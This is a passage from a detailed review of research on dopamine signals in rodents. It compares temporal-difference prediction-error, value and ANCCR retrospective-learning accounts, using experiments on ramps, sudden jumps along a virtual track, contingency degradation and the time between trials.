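| Jump forward | Rises and stays up | Brief spike | Brief spike |
| Longer jump to the same place | Reaches the same level | Larger spike | Larger spike |
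| Pause on the way | Holds its level | Falls to baseline | Fell to baseline |
| Scene moves faster | Reaches the same peak | Higher ramp | Higher ramp |

In 11 mice, the spike after a long jump averaged 2.25 times the peak of the ordinary ramp, and the spike after a short jump averaged 1.35 times that peak. These heights are hard to explain if the signal reports value, because value should be greatest at the goal, and a jump to an earlier position should not produce a higher signal. Nine of the 11 mice individually showed the overall pattern that the error account predicts. The pause is the weakest of the tests because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a mouse might decide that a frozen scene means the trial is over, in which case value would also fall.

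They also tested the assumption that the curve is convex, meaning that it steepens towards the goal. In 15 mice, jumps of equal length from three starting points produced larger spikes nearer the goal, as a convex curve would. Also in 15 mice, the ramps reached a higher level when the scene moved at double speed and a lower one at half speed. The mice's own running speed made no difference.

The spike after a sudden jump seems to depend on the mouse expecting water, not just on startle. Mice that had not learned to expect water on the track showed no such response, and when Kim and colleagues varied the amount of water for ten mice, the spikes were larger in the blocks with more water. The ramps were also larger in those blocks, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

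Kim and colleagues then fitted a value model and an error model to all of these data. The error model fitted far better on the altered trials. On ordinary trials, in which the mouse travelled along the track without interruption, the two models did not differ significantly. Thousands more ordinary trials would probably not have done much to distinguish the models, since both predict such similar ramps on those trials.

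#### From single neurons to dopamine release

Kim and colleagues repeated the tests at several points along the path from cell body to striatum. They recorded 19 dopamine neurons, identified by flashes of light, in four mice. On average, firing rose by about two impulses a second during the approach, which is small compared with the burst after water. A calcium indicator responds slowly, so it exaggerates gradual changes and blunts fast ones. When the researchers converted the firing into the calcium signal it should produce, the ramp became prominent. A calcium signal from the cell bodies and a dopamine sensor in the striatum showed the same main results as the recordings from the nerve fibres.

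This contradicts part of what Mohebi and colleagues concluded, because it means ramps don't need separate local control. Kim and colleagues argue that the firing that Mohebi's group recorded can also explain the group's dopamine measurements over seconds, after accounting for the sensor's slow response. They accept that a mismatch between firing and release may remain over minutes.

Single neurons varied more than the average suggests. Some ramped up and others ramped down, yet 14 of 18 responded more strongly to a long jump than to the same place on an ordinary trial. Neurons that discount at different rates could behave this way. Suppose they all receive the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A neuron's errors would ramp up with a discount factor of 0.9 (0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 6.4) and ramp down with a factor of 0.4 (−0.2, −0.4, −0.8, −1.6). *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset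 et al., 2025) reports evidence that dopamine neurons in mice have different discount rates. A neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another, so the rate seems to be a property of the cell.

#### What the jumps settled

For mice on this track, the jumps rule out the simple value account. No value curve that rises all the way to the goal, whatever its shape, can make a value signal exceed the curve's maximum and then fall back. The result doesn't depend on virtual navigation. Kim and colleagues replaced the track with a black bar that moved down a screen towards the point at which the mice received water, and dopamine ramped again. It spiked when the bar jumped, and in all 11 mice it rose higher when the bar moved faster. Only the test with different starting points did not reach significance.

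The jumps are weaker evidence that the signal is specifically a TD error. Any signal that grows with sudden progress towards a reward and with the reward's size would pass most of these tests. Kim and colleagues also leave open what the signal does. An error signal could still affect how hard an animal works at that moment, which is much of what the value account was meant to explain.

Kim's results in mice also differ from Howe's earlier maze results in rats. Dopamine reached the same peak on quick and slow runs in the rats, but speed changed the peak in the mice. During a pause, dopamine in the rats stayed at a level that matched their distance from the goal, but in the mice it dropped to baseline. The rats controlled their own progress, so a slow run may have been slow only near the start, and a paused rat knew it could continue. Neither point fully explains the differences.

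In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, Farrell, Lak and Saleem (2022) studied mice that did control their progress. Eight mice ran along a virtual corridor and had to learn where to lick for sweetened water, because nothing marked the spot. The ramps in their dopamine neurons grew steeper over training, even though the mice generally slowed down as they approached the water. A steeper ramp also tended to precede a more accurate lick on the next trial, as expected if the ramp helps the mouse learn. But this is a correlation, and attention might well explain both.

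### Why doesn't the error disappear?

*The Role of State Uncertainty in the Dynamics of Dopamine* (Mikhael, Kim and colleagues, 2021) raises two objections to the simple view that dopamine tracks the slope of value. First, if the error is positive at every step of the track on every trial, the learner should keep raising the earlier values until the error is gone. Second, the view seems to predict dopamine ramps in every task, but a fixed delay after a light or a tone usually produces none.

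Their answer is that an animal never knows exactly where it is and keeps correcting its estimate from what it sees on the way. Take the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 again, with a discount factor of 0.5, so that a perfectly informed learner has no error. A mouse at the position worth 4 is about to reach the one worth 8, but it is unsure of this and gives equal chances to the positions worth 4, 8 and 16. These average 9.33, which is higher than the true value of 8 because the value curve is convex. The error is therefore 0.5 × 9.33 − 4, or 0.67. When the mouse arrives, it recognises the pattern on the wall and lowers its estimate to 8. The same calculation gives an error of 0.33 at the position worth 2 and 0.17 at the position worth 1.

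If the mouse learned from these errors in the usual way, all its values would end up too high. Mikhael and colleagues propose that it subtracts a correction when it updates them. The values then stay right and the errors remain. With steady discounting, the error that remains is

δ = V × (exp[(ln γ)²(l² − s²)/2] − 1)

Here l is the spread of the animal's uncertainty about the next position before it arrives, and s is the smaller spread after it has looked around. If nothing it sees reduces the uncertainty, l equals s and the error is zero, which explains why there is no ramp during an unmarked delay. If the surroundings keep reducing the uncertainty by the same amount, the error is a constant fraction of value, so an error signal and a value signal have the same shape throughout the approach.

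Mikhael and colleagues tested this by darkening the walls of the track as the mouse approached the water. Their model predicts that dopamine should at first climb higher than on a bright track, because the mouse's growing uncertainty raises its estimate of the value ahead. Near the goal, where nothing more valuable lies ahead, the same uncertainty lowers the estimate, so dopamine should fall. In 11 mice, dopamine rose and then fell as predicted. The mice kept licking more as they neared the water, so they had evidently not given up on the trial, and a value signal should not have fallen. The dopamine response to the water was also larger after a dark approach.

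Earlier papers offered other explanations for a lasting error. In *Striatal dopamine ramping may indicate flexible reinforcement learning with forgetting*, Morita and Kato (2014) proposed that learned values fade, so the learner has to keep relearning them and the error persists. Lloyd and Dayan suggested, among other possibilities, that one part of the brain is uncertain when another part will act, and that the error appears as this uncertainty resolves just before the action. That would explain the short rises before a lever press better than the long ramps in the maze.

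#### Two sources of value

Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, give a different answer, which is that the error does disappear, but slowly. In their model, the brain estimates value in two ways. It stores cached values in the striatum and adjusts them a little at a time by TD learning. It also infers value from what it knows of its surroundings, by discounting the reward at the goal according to the distance left to cover. The error combines the two:

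δ = r + γ[kV_inferred(next state) + (1 − k)V_cached(next state)] − V_cached(present state)

The number k, from 0 to 1, sets the weight of the inferred value. Inferred value appears in the target that the learner moves towards but not in the prediction it subtracts, because the learner needs to correct the cached value. In simulations, cached values reached the right level faster this way than with ordinary TD learning. Including inferred value in both the target and the prediction made learning slower than ordinary TD.

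Early in training, the cached values are close to zero while the inferred values are already about right. If the inferred values are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and γ and k are both 0.5, the errors are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The errors shrink as the cached values approach the inferred ones. The animal performs well long before then because it can act on the inferred values.

The model fits several findings that simpler accounts explain poorly. In one set of recordings that Priestley and Akam simulate, mice ran back and forth between a large reward and a small one. Ramps appeared within a few trials, faded over many days of practice and came back when the experimenters swapped the rewards. In a maze study by Krausz and colleagues (2023), a reward at a goal strengthened the ramp on the rat's next visit, even when the rat took a different route. Ordinary TD learning would have updated only the values along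 the route the rat had already taken. Mohebi and colleagues had used this kind of rapid change to argue that the signal was not a prediction error.

Priestley and Akam also reproduced the jumps and the changes of speed. But to reproduce the pause, they had to assume that inferred value stops contributing while the scene is still, an assumption the main equations don't require. They object that Mikhael's model needs the animal to be less certain about the state it is entering than about the one it is leaving. They cite stimulation experiments that suggest the circuit subtracts a delayed copy of a single value signal, and a copy would carry the same uncertainty as the original.

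The evidence on fading is mixed. *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release*, a study of rats, found ramps that remained stable over 14 days of training and appeared only in rats that had to act for the reward. These results are hard to reconcile with the dual-process model, because the ramps were stable, and with the sensory-feedback model, because the cue did not change as the reward approached. Farrell's ramps grew with training, which fits the dual-process model only if those mice were still at an early stage of learning. Priestley and Akam's most direct prediction is that silencing the pathway from the frontal cortex to the ventral tegmental area should abolish ramps.

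### The interval between trials

All of these models treat a trial as ending at the reward, so their equations leave out how long the animal then waits for the next trial. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that this wait strongly affects dopamine ramps. Nine mice heard an eight-second tone and received sugar water one second after it ended. The tone either stayed at one pitch or changed pitch steadily, which showed how close the reward was. The interval between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds.

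Dopamine ramped only when the interval was short and the pitch changed. The ramps appeared on the first day of that arrangement and disappeared on the first day after it ended. A second group of nine mice went through the conditions in a different order and showed the same result. Within the condition that produced ramps, the ramps were shallower on trials that followed a longer wait.

The mice licked in anticipation of the reward in every condition, so a failure to learn does not explain why some conditions produced no ramps. The ramps also were not just dopamine recovering from a dip after the previous reward, because the short interval with a constant pitch would have allowed the same recovery and produced no ramp. Floeder and colleagues then had mice run along a virtual corridor and again found ramps only with short intervals, although in this task the change took several days and the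 statistical evidence was weaker.

The effect of the changing pitch fits the sensory-feedback account well, but the effect of the interval doesn't, at least without some addition, since the tone gives a mouse the same information about the reward after a long wait as after a short one. Floeder and colleagues had predicted the interval's effect from ANCCR, the rival model in which dopamine marks events whose causes are worth finding, and in which frequent events shorten the animal's memory for past cues. They concede that ANCCR does not easily explain why ramps fade with practice in some navigation tasks. Their experiment included no jumps or changes of speed, so it doesn't test value against error the way Kim's did.

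## Does dopamine look forward to rewards or back to their causes?

A TD learner starts from a cue and estimates how much reward will follow, whereas in ANCCR (pronounced "anchor") the animal starts from a reward and searches its memory for what came before. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues introduced the model in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). They argue that looking back is easier because an animal meets far more sights and sounds than rewards, and it has to search its memory only when a reward arrives. In their account, dopamine marks an event as a "meaningful causal target", an event whose causes are worth learning, rather than signaling an error in predicted reward. The model comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, which also ran the experiment on ramps and the interval between trials.

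### From memory traces to a dopamine signal

In ANCCR, every event leaves a memory trace that fades exponentially. Let E be the current strength of a cue's trace. Whenever a reward arrives, the animal updates a running average of E:

M(cue at rewards) ← (1 − α) × M(cue at rewards) + α × E

Here α is the learning rate. The animal also keeps a baseline average of the same trace, which it updates at every moment, with or without a reward:

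M(cue) ← (1 − α₀) × M(cue) + α₀ × E

If the first average is higher than the second, the cue has come before rewards more often than it would by chance. The difference between the two averages is the retrospective contingency.

Suppose a session consists of 1,000 short periods. A cue occurs in 100 of them, a reward follows every cue, and there are no other rewards. The probability that a cue preceded a given reward is 1, and the probability that a randomly chosen period contains a cue is 0.1. The retrospective contingency is the difference, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

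To decide whether to lick after a cue, an animal needs to know how likely a reward is to follow. This can be very different from how often the cue precedes rewards. Every lottery winner bought a ticket, but hardly any tickets win. ANCCR uses Bayes' rule to convert one probability into the other:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The term on the left is the probability of a reward given the cue. Subtracting the overall probability of a reward gives the prospective contingency. The net contingency is a weighted average:

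net contingency = w × prospective contingency + (1 − w) × retrospective contingency

The table applies these steps to four situations, with w at 0.5 and the cue always in 100 of the 1,000 periods.

| Situation | Retrospective contingency | Prospective contingency | Net contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward follows every cue | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward follows one cue in ten | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.5 |
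| Reward follows every cue, and 100 more come without a cue | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rewards stop after training (extinction) | Stays at 0.9, as no reward triggers an update | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.45 |

When the net contingency between a cue and a reward passes a threshold, the animal treats the cue as a cause of the reward. It then looks for what causes the cue, and learns the delay between the cue and the reward.

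The last step adjusts for other causes. In blocking, for example, the added sound has a high net contingency with reward, but the light accounts for most of it. The model subtracts that part, which leaves little for the sound.

The adjusted net contingency sets the size of the dopamine response. Jeong and colleagues simulated this rule and reproduced the classic dopamine responses to cues, rewards and missing rewards. They concluded that earlier experiments had tested dopamine only in situations where the two theories make similar predictions.

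### Eleven tests

Jeong and colleagues then designed eleven tests for which the two theories predicted different, often opposite, results. They measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for a prediction error is strongest, and used seven or eight mice in most tests.

In the first test, eight mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water without any cue, at random times averaging 12 seconds apart. In a TD model, the error is largest for the first drops and then shrinks a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in this place. In ANCCR, the response depends on how far the rate of sugar measured at each drop exceeds the baseline rate. A mouse with no experience of sugar has no record of either rate, so the response should start low and grow. The measured dopamine response grew in every mouse and levelled off at a high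 value.

No prediction error can exceed the value of a completely unpredicted reward. The growth is therefore a problem for TD, unless the sugar became more valuable to the mice as they got used to it. Jeong and colleagues reject that explanation because the mice licked at high rates from the first drop. The licking shows that the mice wanted the sugar, but only roughly how much.

In the fourth test, mice first learned that sugar came three seconds after a tone began, and the researchers then permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds. TD predicts a smaller response to the tone because it discounts later rewards more. ANCCR predicts little change, because the tone still counts as a cause of the sugar and nine seconds is still short compared with the half-minute between trials. The mice soon adjusted their licking to the new delay, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change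 significantly.

How strongly this counts against TD depends on how steeply mice discount delayed rewards. If a reward keeps 90% of its value for each second of waiting, the value of the tone should fall from 0.73 to 0.39, which would be easy to detect. If the reward keeps 99%, the tone's value should fall only from 0.97 to 0.91, and an experiment with seven mice could easily fail to detect that.

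In the sixth test, the mice no longer got any sugar. A TD learner lowers the tone's value to zero, so the dopamine response should disappear along with the licking. In ANCCR, the mouse updates its memory of what precedes sugar only when sugar arrives, so the memory and part of the dopamine response should survive. The mice abruptly stopped licking, but the tone kept triggering dopamine release well after that. This fits the common finding that animals relearn an extinguished association much faster than they first learned it. But a TD learner might also stop licking once the tone's value fell below some threshold, while the value and the dopamine response were still above zero.

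The eighth test removed the clear separation between trials. A quarter-second tone always led to sugar three seconds after it ended. The tones came at random, 33 seconds apart on average, so a second tone sometimes sounded while a mouse was still waiting for the first drop. Jeong and colleagues' TD model treats the second tone as the start of a new trial. It counts the first drop as missed and predicts the next one only after another full delay, which gives a negative error. In ANCCR, the second tone is another cause of sugar. The dopamine response to it should be positive, but smaller than usual because tones have just become more frequent. The researchers found this smaller positive response.

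The TD model's prediction of a negative error depends on the assumption that each tone restarts the trial. After the second tone, a learner with a separate countdown for each tone would predict two drops instead of one, and its error would be positive.

The other seven tests also favoured ANCCR.

| Test | TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sugar after short and long waits | Larger response after a short wait | Larger response after a long wait | Larger after a long wait |
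| Learning that a tone predicts sugar | Dopamine response and licking develop together | Dopamine response comes first, then licking starts abruptly | Dopamine response came first |
| Dopamine at the old reward time, after the change from three to nine seconds | Dip | No dip | No dip |
| Extra sugar between trials | No change in the response to the tone, if the model covers only the time from tone to sugar | Rapid fall | Faster fall than in extinction |
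| Position of the response within the delay during learning | Moves back from the reward to the tone | Grows at the tone without moving | Grew at the tone |
| Two tones in sequence, then sugar | Response to the second tone grows first | Both responses grow together, then separate | Grew together, then separated |
| Suppression of dopamine from the second tone until the sugar | No learning | Slower learning, but mostly intact | Every mouse learned |

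Laboratories disagree about whether the dopamine response moves back through the delay. Amo and colleagues reported in another 2022 study of mice that it does. If it does not, this would rule out only learners that pass value back one step at a time. The result would still be consistent with a Monte Carlo learner, which also uses prediction errors.

*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, in The Transmitter, includes a reply to the 2022 paper from Naoshige Uchida of Harvard University, whose laboratory ran the teleport experiment. He points out that TD learning is a broad class of models and that Jeong and colleagues tested only fairly simple ones. Other TD models, with suitable settings or some modifications, can explain some of the same data. Jeong and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not rule out every possible state representation, though they consider the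 freedom to choose one a fault in the theory.

Uchida also doubts that looking back is what separates the theories. A TD learner looks back too, because each error corrects the value of a state the learner has already left. Uchida sees a more important difference in what the animal learns. In TD it learns the value of each state, while in ANCCR it learns probabilities that connect events. In ANCCR the animal also learns mainly when something significant happens, rather than from moment to moment.

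Two of Uchida's objections concern specific findings. The first is that ANCCR does not produce the brief dopamine spikes that followed sudden jumps along a virtual track. Jeong and colleagues had said their model reproduced those results, but Uchida's group examined the output of the model's code and found that it did not match. The second objection concerns omitted rewards. If one cue predicts a reward with 90% probability and another with 10%, omitting the reward causes a deeper dip in dopamine after the first cue. TD predicts this directly, because the error is −0.9 after the first cue and −0.1 after the second. According to Uchida, ANCCR can match the pattern only with arbitrary and untested assumptions.

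### Extra rewards with and without a cue

The two sides have argued most thoroughly about contingency degradation. In this procedure, an animal learns that a cue predicts a reward, then also starts to receive the reward without the cue. The cue predicts reward as reliably as before, but the animal responds to it less. A TD model can explain this only if it assigns value to the time between trials. In such a model, the dopamine response to a cue reflects the change in value when the cue appears. Free rewards raise the value of the period before the cue, so the change is smaller.

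*Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by giving rats two kinds of reward. One sound predicted grain pellets and another predicted sugar water, each with a probability of 50%. The researchers then also delivered one of the rewards between trials. This should have raised the value of the waiting period equally for both sounds. But the rats' behavioral and dopamine responses both weakened more for the sound whose reward was also given between trials. ANCCR, which tracks each pair of cue and reward separately, fitted these results better than a standard TD model.

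In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) later reported that more elaborate TD models could reproduce the rat results. Their experiment, from Uchida's laboratory, tested a case in which ANCCR and TD make different predictions. Mice learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time and that odour B never did. Blank trials made up 40% of the total. The researchers then added water to three-quarters of the blank trials. For one group of mice the extra water came without warning, and for another it followed a new odour, C. Both groups received the same amount of water, so a difference in thirst can't explain the results.

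When the extra water came unannounced, the mice licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. When odour C announced the extra water, licking after A did not change. The dopamine response to A still fell, but much less, although the paper's abstract describes that response as unchanged. These recordings came from eight mice with unannounced water and five with odour C.

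ANCCR predicts about the same result for both groups because its calculation starts from how often A precedes water, which was half the time in both. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced the difference between the groups.

In the TD account, the difference comes from the value just before odour A. Unannounced water can arrive at any moment, but water that follows C is always at least 3.5 seconds away. At the discount rate in Qian and colleagues' simulations, water 3.5 seconds away is worth about a quarter as much as immediate water. Suppose odour A always brings value to 0.6, and value just before it is 0.1 in the original training, 0.4 with unannounced water and 0.2 with odour C. The responses to A are then 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the order the researchers observed.

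The explanation needs the right state representation, and Qian and colleagues tried several. A model with no states between trials predicted no change in either group. A model that timed the whole interval perfectly predicted a similar fall in both. A model with a single background state gave the right pattern, but only with steeper discounting than earlier studies had found. The best model had two states for the interval, one for waiting and one for the period just before the next trial. In this model, the mouse became steadily more confident that it had moved from the first to the second. This also matched the behaviour of mice that received unannounced water, which stopped licking after odour B, when no water would come for some time, and gradually started again.

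Qian and colleagues had chosen these states by hand. To test whether a learner could find them unaided, they trained small recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, to predict future reward. The networks received only the odours and the water as input and learned from TD errors. They reproduced the main results and developed internal states similar to the hand-chosen ones.

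#### The reply from the ANCCR laboratory

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, argue that mice treat odours A and C as partly the same cue. When C announces the extra water, some odour still comes before every drop. The mouse therefore keeps a general memory that odours precede water, which protects its response to A. Unannounced water weakens both the general memory and the specific memory of A. As evidence, they note that Qian's mice learned about C quickly, as they would if generalising from A. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They also concede that neither ANCCR nor the TD models naturally include generalisation between cues.

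Their paper also reports a new experiment that is harder for TD to explain. Mice learned that tones A and B each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard A repeatedly without sugar. A second group also heard A without sugar, but between those trials it still heard B, with sugar half the time. Both groups stopped licking after A. The researchers then extinguished B in both groups and restored the original training. The first group relearned A within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned it.

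ANCCR predicts this difference because it holds that the animal updates its memory that A precedes sugar only when sugar arrives. Omitting sugar after A therefore leaves the memory unchanged, but each drop of sugar without A before it weakens the memory.

Some prediction-error models explain the result with hidden contexts. In these models, mice in the first group conclude that they are in a new situation without sugar, and keep their old memory for later. Mice in the second group still get sugar after B, so they assume the old situation continues and overwrite what they knew about A.

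The researchers tested this with a third group, which had five days of A without sugar and then a period of B with sugar. By the time B returned, the memory of A should have been stored with the old context. But these mice also relearned A slowly, though they relearned B quickly. The kind of network that Qian and colleagues used also did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

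Each laboratory in this exchange has simulated its rival's model and found that it fails. These failures count against the versions simulated, but a defender of either theory might build a better one.

### Why a tenth of the trials can be enough

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), also from Namboodiri's laboratory, found that more pairings of cue and reward in an hour did not produce more learning. Learning models usually predict that they would, because they treat each pairing as a unit of experience. Mice heard a short tone and received sugar one second after it ended. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and another about 600, so in an hour-long session the first group had 50 trials and the second had six.

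Mice with 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn to lick after the tone, while mice with 600 seconds needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Burke and colleagues then tested other intervals. The times in the table are rough because they are the average number of trials multiplied by the average time per trial.

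| Time between trials | Average trials to learn | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 1.7 hours |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 1.7 hours |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 1.4 hours |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 1.5 hours |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 3.6 hours |

As the wait between trials increased from 30 to 600 seconds, the number of trials needed for learning fell proportionally, so the total training time hardly changed. This rule did not hold when trials were an hour apart, where it would have predicted learning after 1.3 trials.

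Control groups ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, but 60 seconds apart, learned no faster than mice given 50 a day. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't speed up their learning either. Extra tones without sugar, played during the 600-second wait, did not slow learning.

In these groups, mice that waited longer between rewards also waited longer between tones. To separate the two, the researchers kept the tones 60 seconds apart but gave sugar after only half of them. The mice that learned did so after 45 rewards, about half the usual number, so learning depended on the time between rewards, not the time between tones. When sugar followed only one tone in ten, the dopamine response appeared after a median of five rewards, compared with four in the 600-second group.

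The kind of reward also mattered. Some mice in a 600-second condition received free chocolate milk between trials, and they needed 12 trials to learn. The rule predicts 8.5 trials if only sugar counts and 26.8 if every reward counts, so the mice seem to have tracked the two rewards mostly separately, with some confusion between the sweet liquids.

#### Where ANCCR gets the rule

Burke and colleagues derive the rule from the conversion between backward and forward probabilities. Bayes' rule combines how often the cue precedes a reward with the overall rates of cues and rewards. The answer makes sense only if the animal has estimated all of these over the same length of time. It would be a mistake to combine a probability from the past hour with rates from the past minute. The animal updates the overall rates continuously, but it updates the backward probability only when a reward arrives.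 If rewards are rare, each update has to count for more. Making the two periods equal gives

α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(T/Δt)

where T is the time between rewards and Δt is the time between updates of the baseline. When α is small, this is close to α₀T/Δt, so the learning rate is proportional to the time between rewards. With the settings that fitted the mice best, α is about 0.013 in the 60-second group and 0.11 in the 600-second group. The formula also flattens at long intervals, because α cannot exceed 1. At one hour it gives 0.51, whereas strict proportionality would give 0.72.

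#### Can TD use an adjustable learning rate?

The results rule out any model in which the amount learned from each pairing is the same however far apart the rewards are. They are also hard to explain with a TD model that assigns value to the time between trials. In such a model, a longer wait lowers that value, which makes the tone more surprising and speeds up learning somewhat. But the best version Burke and colleagues found still needed more total time to learn when the trials were further apart.

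They then gave the TD model a learning rate that grew with the time between rewards, as in ANCCR. This brought its fit to the behaviour close to ANCCR's. On a standard measure, where lower is better, ordinary TD scored 445.5, TD with the adjusted rate 352.7 and ANCCR 347.2. The adjusted model still took longer to learn when trials were far apart and did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine response to the tone.

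An adjustable learning rate therefore solves most of the problem for TD, but the theory gives no reason why the rate should depend on the time between rewards, or between rewards of one kind, when a TD learner updates its estimates at every moment. Qian and colleagues had already suggested that TD models might improve if their settings could vary with the task, as some of ANCCR's do. But the speed of learning is separate from what dopamine signals at a given moment, and a prediction error could drive learning at any speed.

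The mice that received sugar half the time gave Burke and colleagues more direct evidence about the signal. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip at the missing sugar appeared only after about 107. In a standard TD model, the two should develop together, or the dip should come first, because the moments just before the reward gain value first. In ANCCR, a missing reward produces no dip until the animal has learned to treat the tone as a cause of the reward. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a TD model could explain the delay if the animal learned the timing of the reward later than the association between tone and reward.

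*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third account, in which learning is faster the more a cue reveals about when a reward will come. The measure is the rate of reward during the cue divided by the overall rate. In Burke's 60-second group, sugar came 1.25 seconds after the tone began and once every 64 seconds overall, a ratio of about 51. The ratio was about 480 in the 600-second group, so this account also predicts faster learning in that group. Balsam and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fitting more rewarded trials into the same time does not shorten training, so that part of Burke's result is not entirely new.

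The mice that received sugar after only half the tones are a problem for this account. Leaving out half the rewards doubles both the time per reward spent waiting after a tone and the total time per reward, so the ratio stays at 51. Burke and colleagues point out that the account therefore predicts no change in the number of rewards a mouse needs to learn, but their mice needed only half as many.

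### What each side still cannot explain

The TD account has trouble fitting two of these experiments at once. Qian and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.925 for every fifth of a second. At that rate, a reward nine seconds away is worth a tenth as much as one three seconds away. The dopamine response to the tone should therefore have almost disappeared when Jeong and colleagues lengthened the delay in 2022, but it did not change significantly. Less steep discounting would fit that result better, but it would also reduce the difference between unannounced water and water after odour C, which Qian's explanation depends on. Mice may discount less steeply in tasks with longer delays, but TD would then need a rule for setting the discount rate as well as the learning rate.

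TD models also do not readily explain why the response to random sugar grows in untrained mice. They have difficulty explaining why a memory is lost when sugar arrives days after extinction, at least in the versions that researchers have simulated so far.

ANCCR still doesn't convincingly explain why dopamine spikes after sudden jumps towards a reward, or why the dip at a missing reward is deeper when the reward was more likely. It can explain Qian's results only if generalisation between cues is added, and nobody has yet specified in advance how strong that generalisation should be for a given pair of cues.

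The original model also wrongly predicted almost no dopamine response when an untrained mouse gets its first drop of sugar. Burke and colleagues found that this response was already fairly large, and they added a fixed, innate response to reward in their simulations. The response still grew with further rewards, as it had in 2022, and a prediction error cannot easily explain that growth.

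## How can a model fit the data well and still be wrong?

Value and prediction error are different quantities, but in many experiments they rise and fall together. Suppose three cues are followed by a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the time between trials has a value of 0.2. With no discounting, the value at each cue equals its reward probability, and the TD error when the cue appears is that value minus 0.2.

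| Probability of reward | Value at the cue | Error at the cue | Error if the reward comes | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

At the cue, value and error always differ by exactly 0.2, so they correlate perfectly. A signal that correlates with value must correlate equally well with error, and more trials of the same kind won't show which one it represents. An experimenter can tell them apart when the reward arrives, because the error is then largest after the cue with the lowest value. Changing the background also makes it possible to tell them apart at the cue. If free rewards raise the background's value from 0.2 to 0.4, the errors at the cues drop by 0.2 while the cues' values stay the same.

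On rewarded trials, the prediction error equals the surprise, which is the size of the error without its sign. A neuron that responds to anything unexpected would therefore look just like one that signals prediction error. Unrewarded trials distinguish the two, because after the most promising cue the error falls to −0.9 while the surprise rises to 0.9.

In the doctoral thesis *Neural Representation of Economic Parameters by Dopamine Release* (2012), Hart measured dopamine in rats that had learned cues with different probabilities of reward. After training, dopamine late in the cue matched the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), much as in Fiorillo's monkeys. Hart then compared trials that came after two rewards with trials that came after two omissions. If two rewards raised a rat's estimate of the probability by, say, 0.1, the variance would rise for a 25% cue (from 0.19 to 0.23) but fall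 for a 75% cue (from 0.19 to 0.13). Dopamine was higher after two rewards for both cues, so it wasn't tracking variance, despite the earlier match.

Hart suggests that the signal reflects p(1 − V), the probability of a reward multiplied by the size of the positive error it would cause. Early in training, V is near zero, so the product is close to p, which fits the early sessions. Later, V equals p, and the product becomes the variance, p(1 − p). But this doesn't easily explain the effect of recent rewards. If only V rises after two rewards, the product falls, and if V and p rise together, the product is the variance again.

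### Is TD learning too flexible to test?

Vijay Namboodiri, whose laboratory developed ANCCR, thinks the prediction-error account has a more fundamental problem than correlated quantities. In an essay for The Transmitter, he argues that TD learning is a family of models with no limit on its degrees of freedom, because the theory doesn't specify the state representation. Researchers count a fit by any one version as a success for the family, and if every known version fails, they can still hope that an unknown one will succeed. Some colleagues have told him that the account can't be falsified and is better treated as a framework for thinking.

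The TD formula itself seems to support him. Rearranged, it reads

V(present state) = r + γV(next state) − δ

For any recorded signal δ, we can find values that make it a perfect TD error by working backwards from the end of the trial, where value is zero. For example, if δ is 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5 on three steps, with a reward of 1 on the last step and no discounting, those values are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5.

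However, a TD learner can't keep whatever values a modeller gives it. If the reward always comes, repeated updates will raise all three values to 1 and the errors will disappear. More generally, once learning has settled, the errors that follow any one state must average zero, or that state's value would still be changing. This holds for every TD learner that stores a separate value for each state and uses the standard update, however it divides the task into states. A signal that stayed above the zero-error level at every moment of every trial for weeks would be inconsistent with all of them. Mikhael and colleagues therefore had to change the update rule as well as the state representation to explain lasting ramps.

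So Namboodiri's charge is too strong for the standard update rule, but fair if researchers can change the rule too. The constraint is also hard to apply in practice, because researchers can't tell from a fluorescent sensor which brightness corresponds to zero error.

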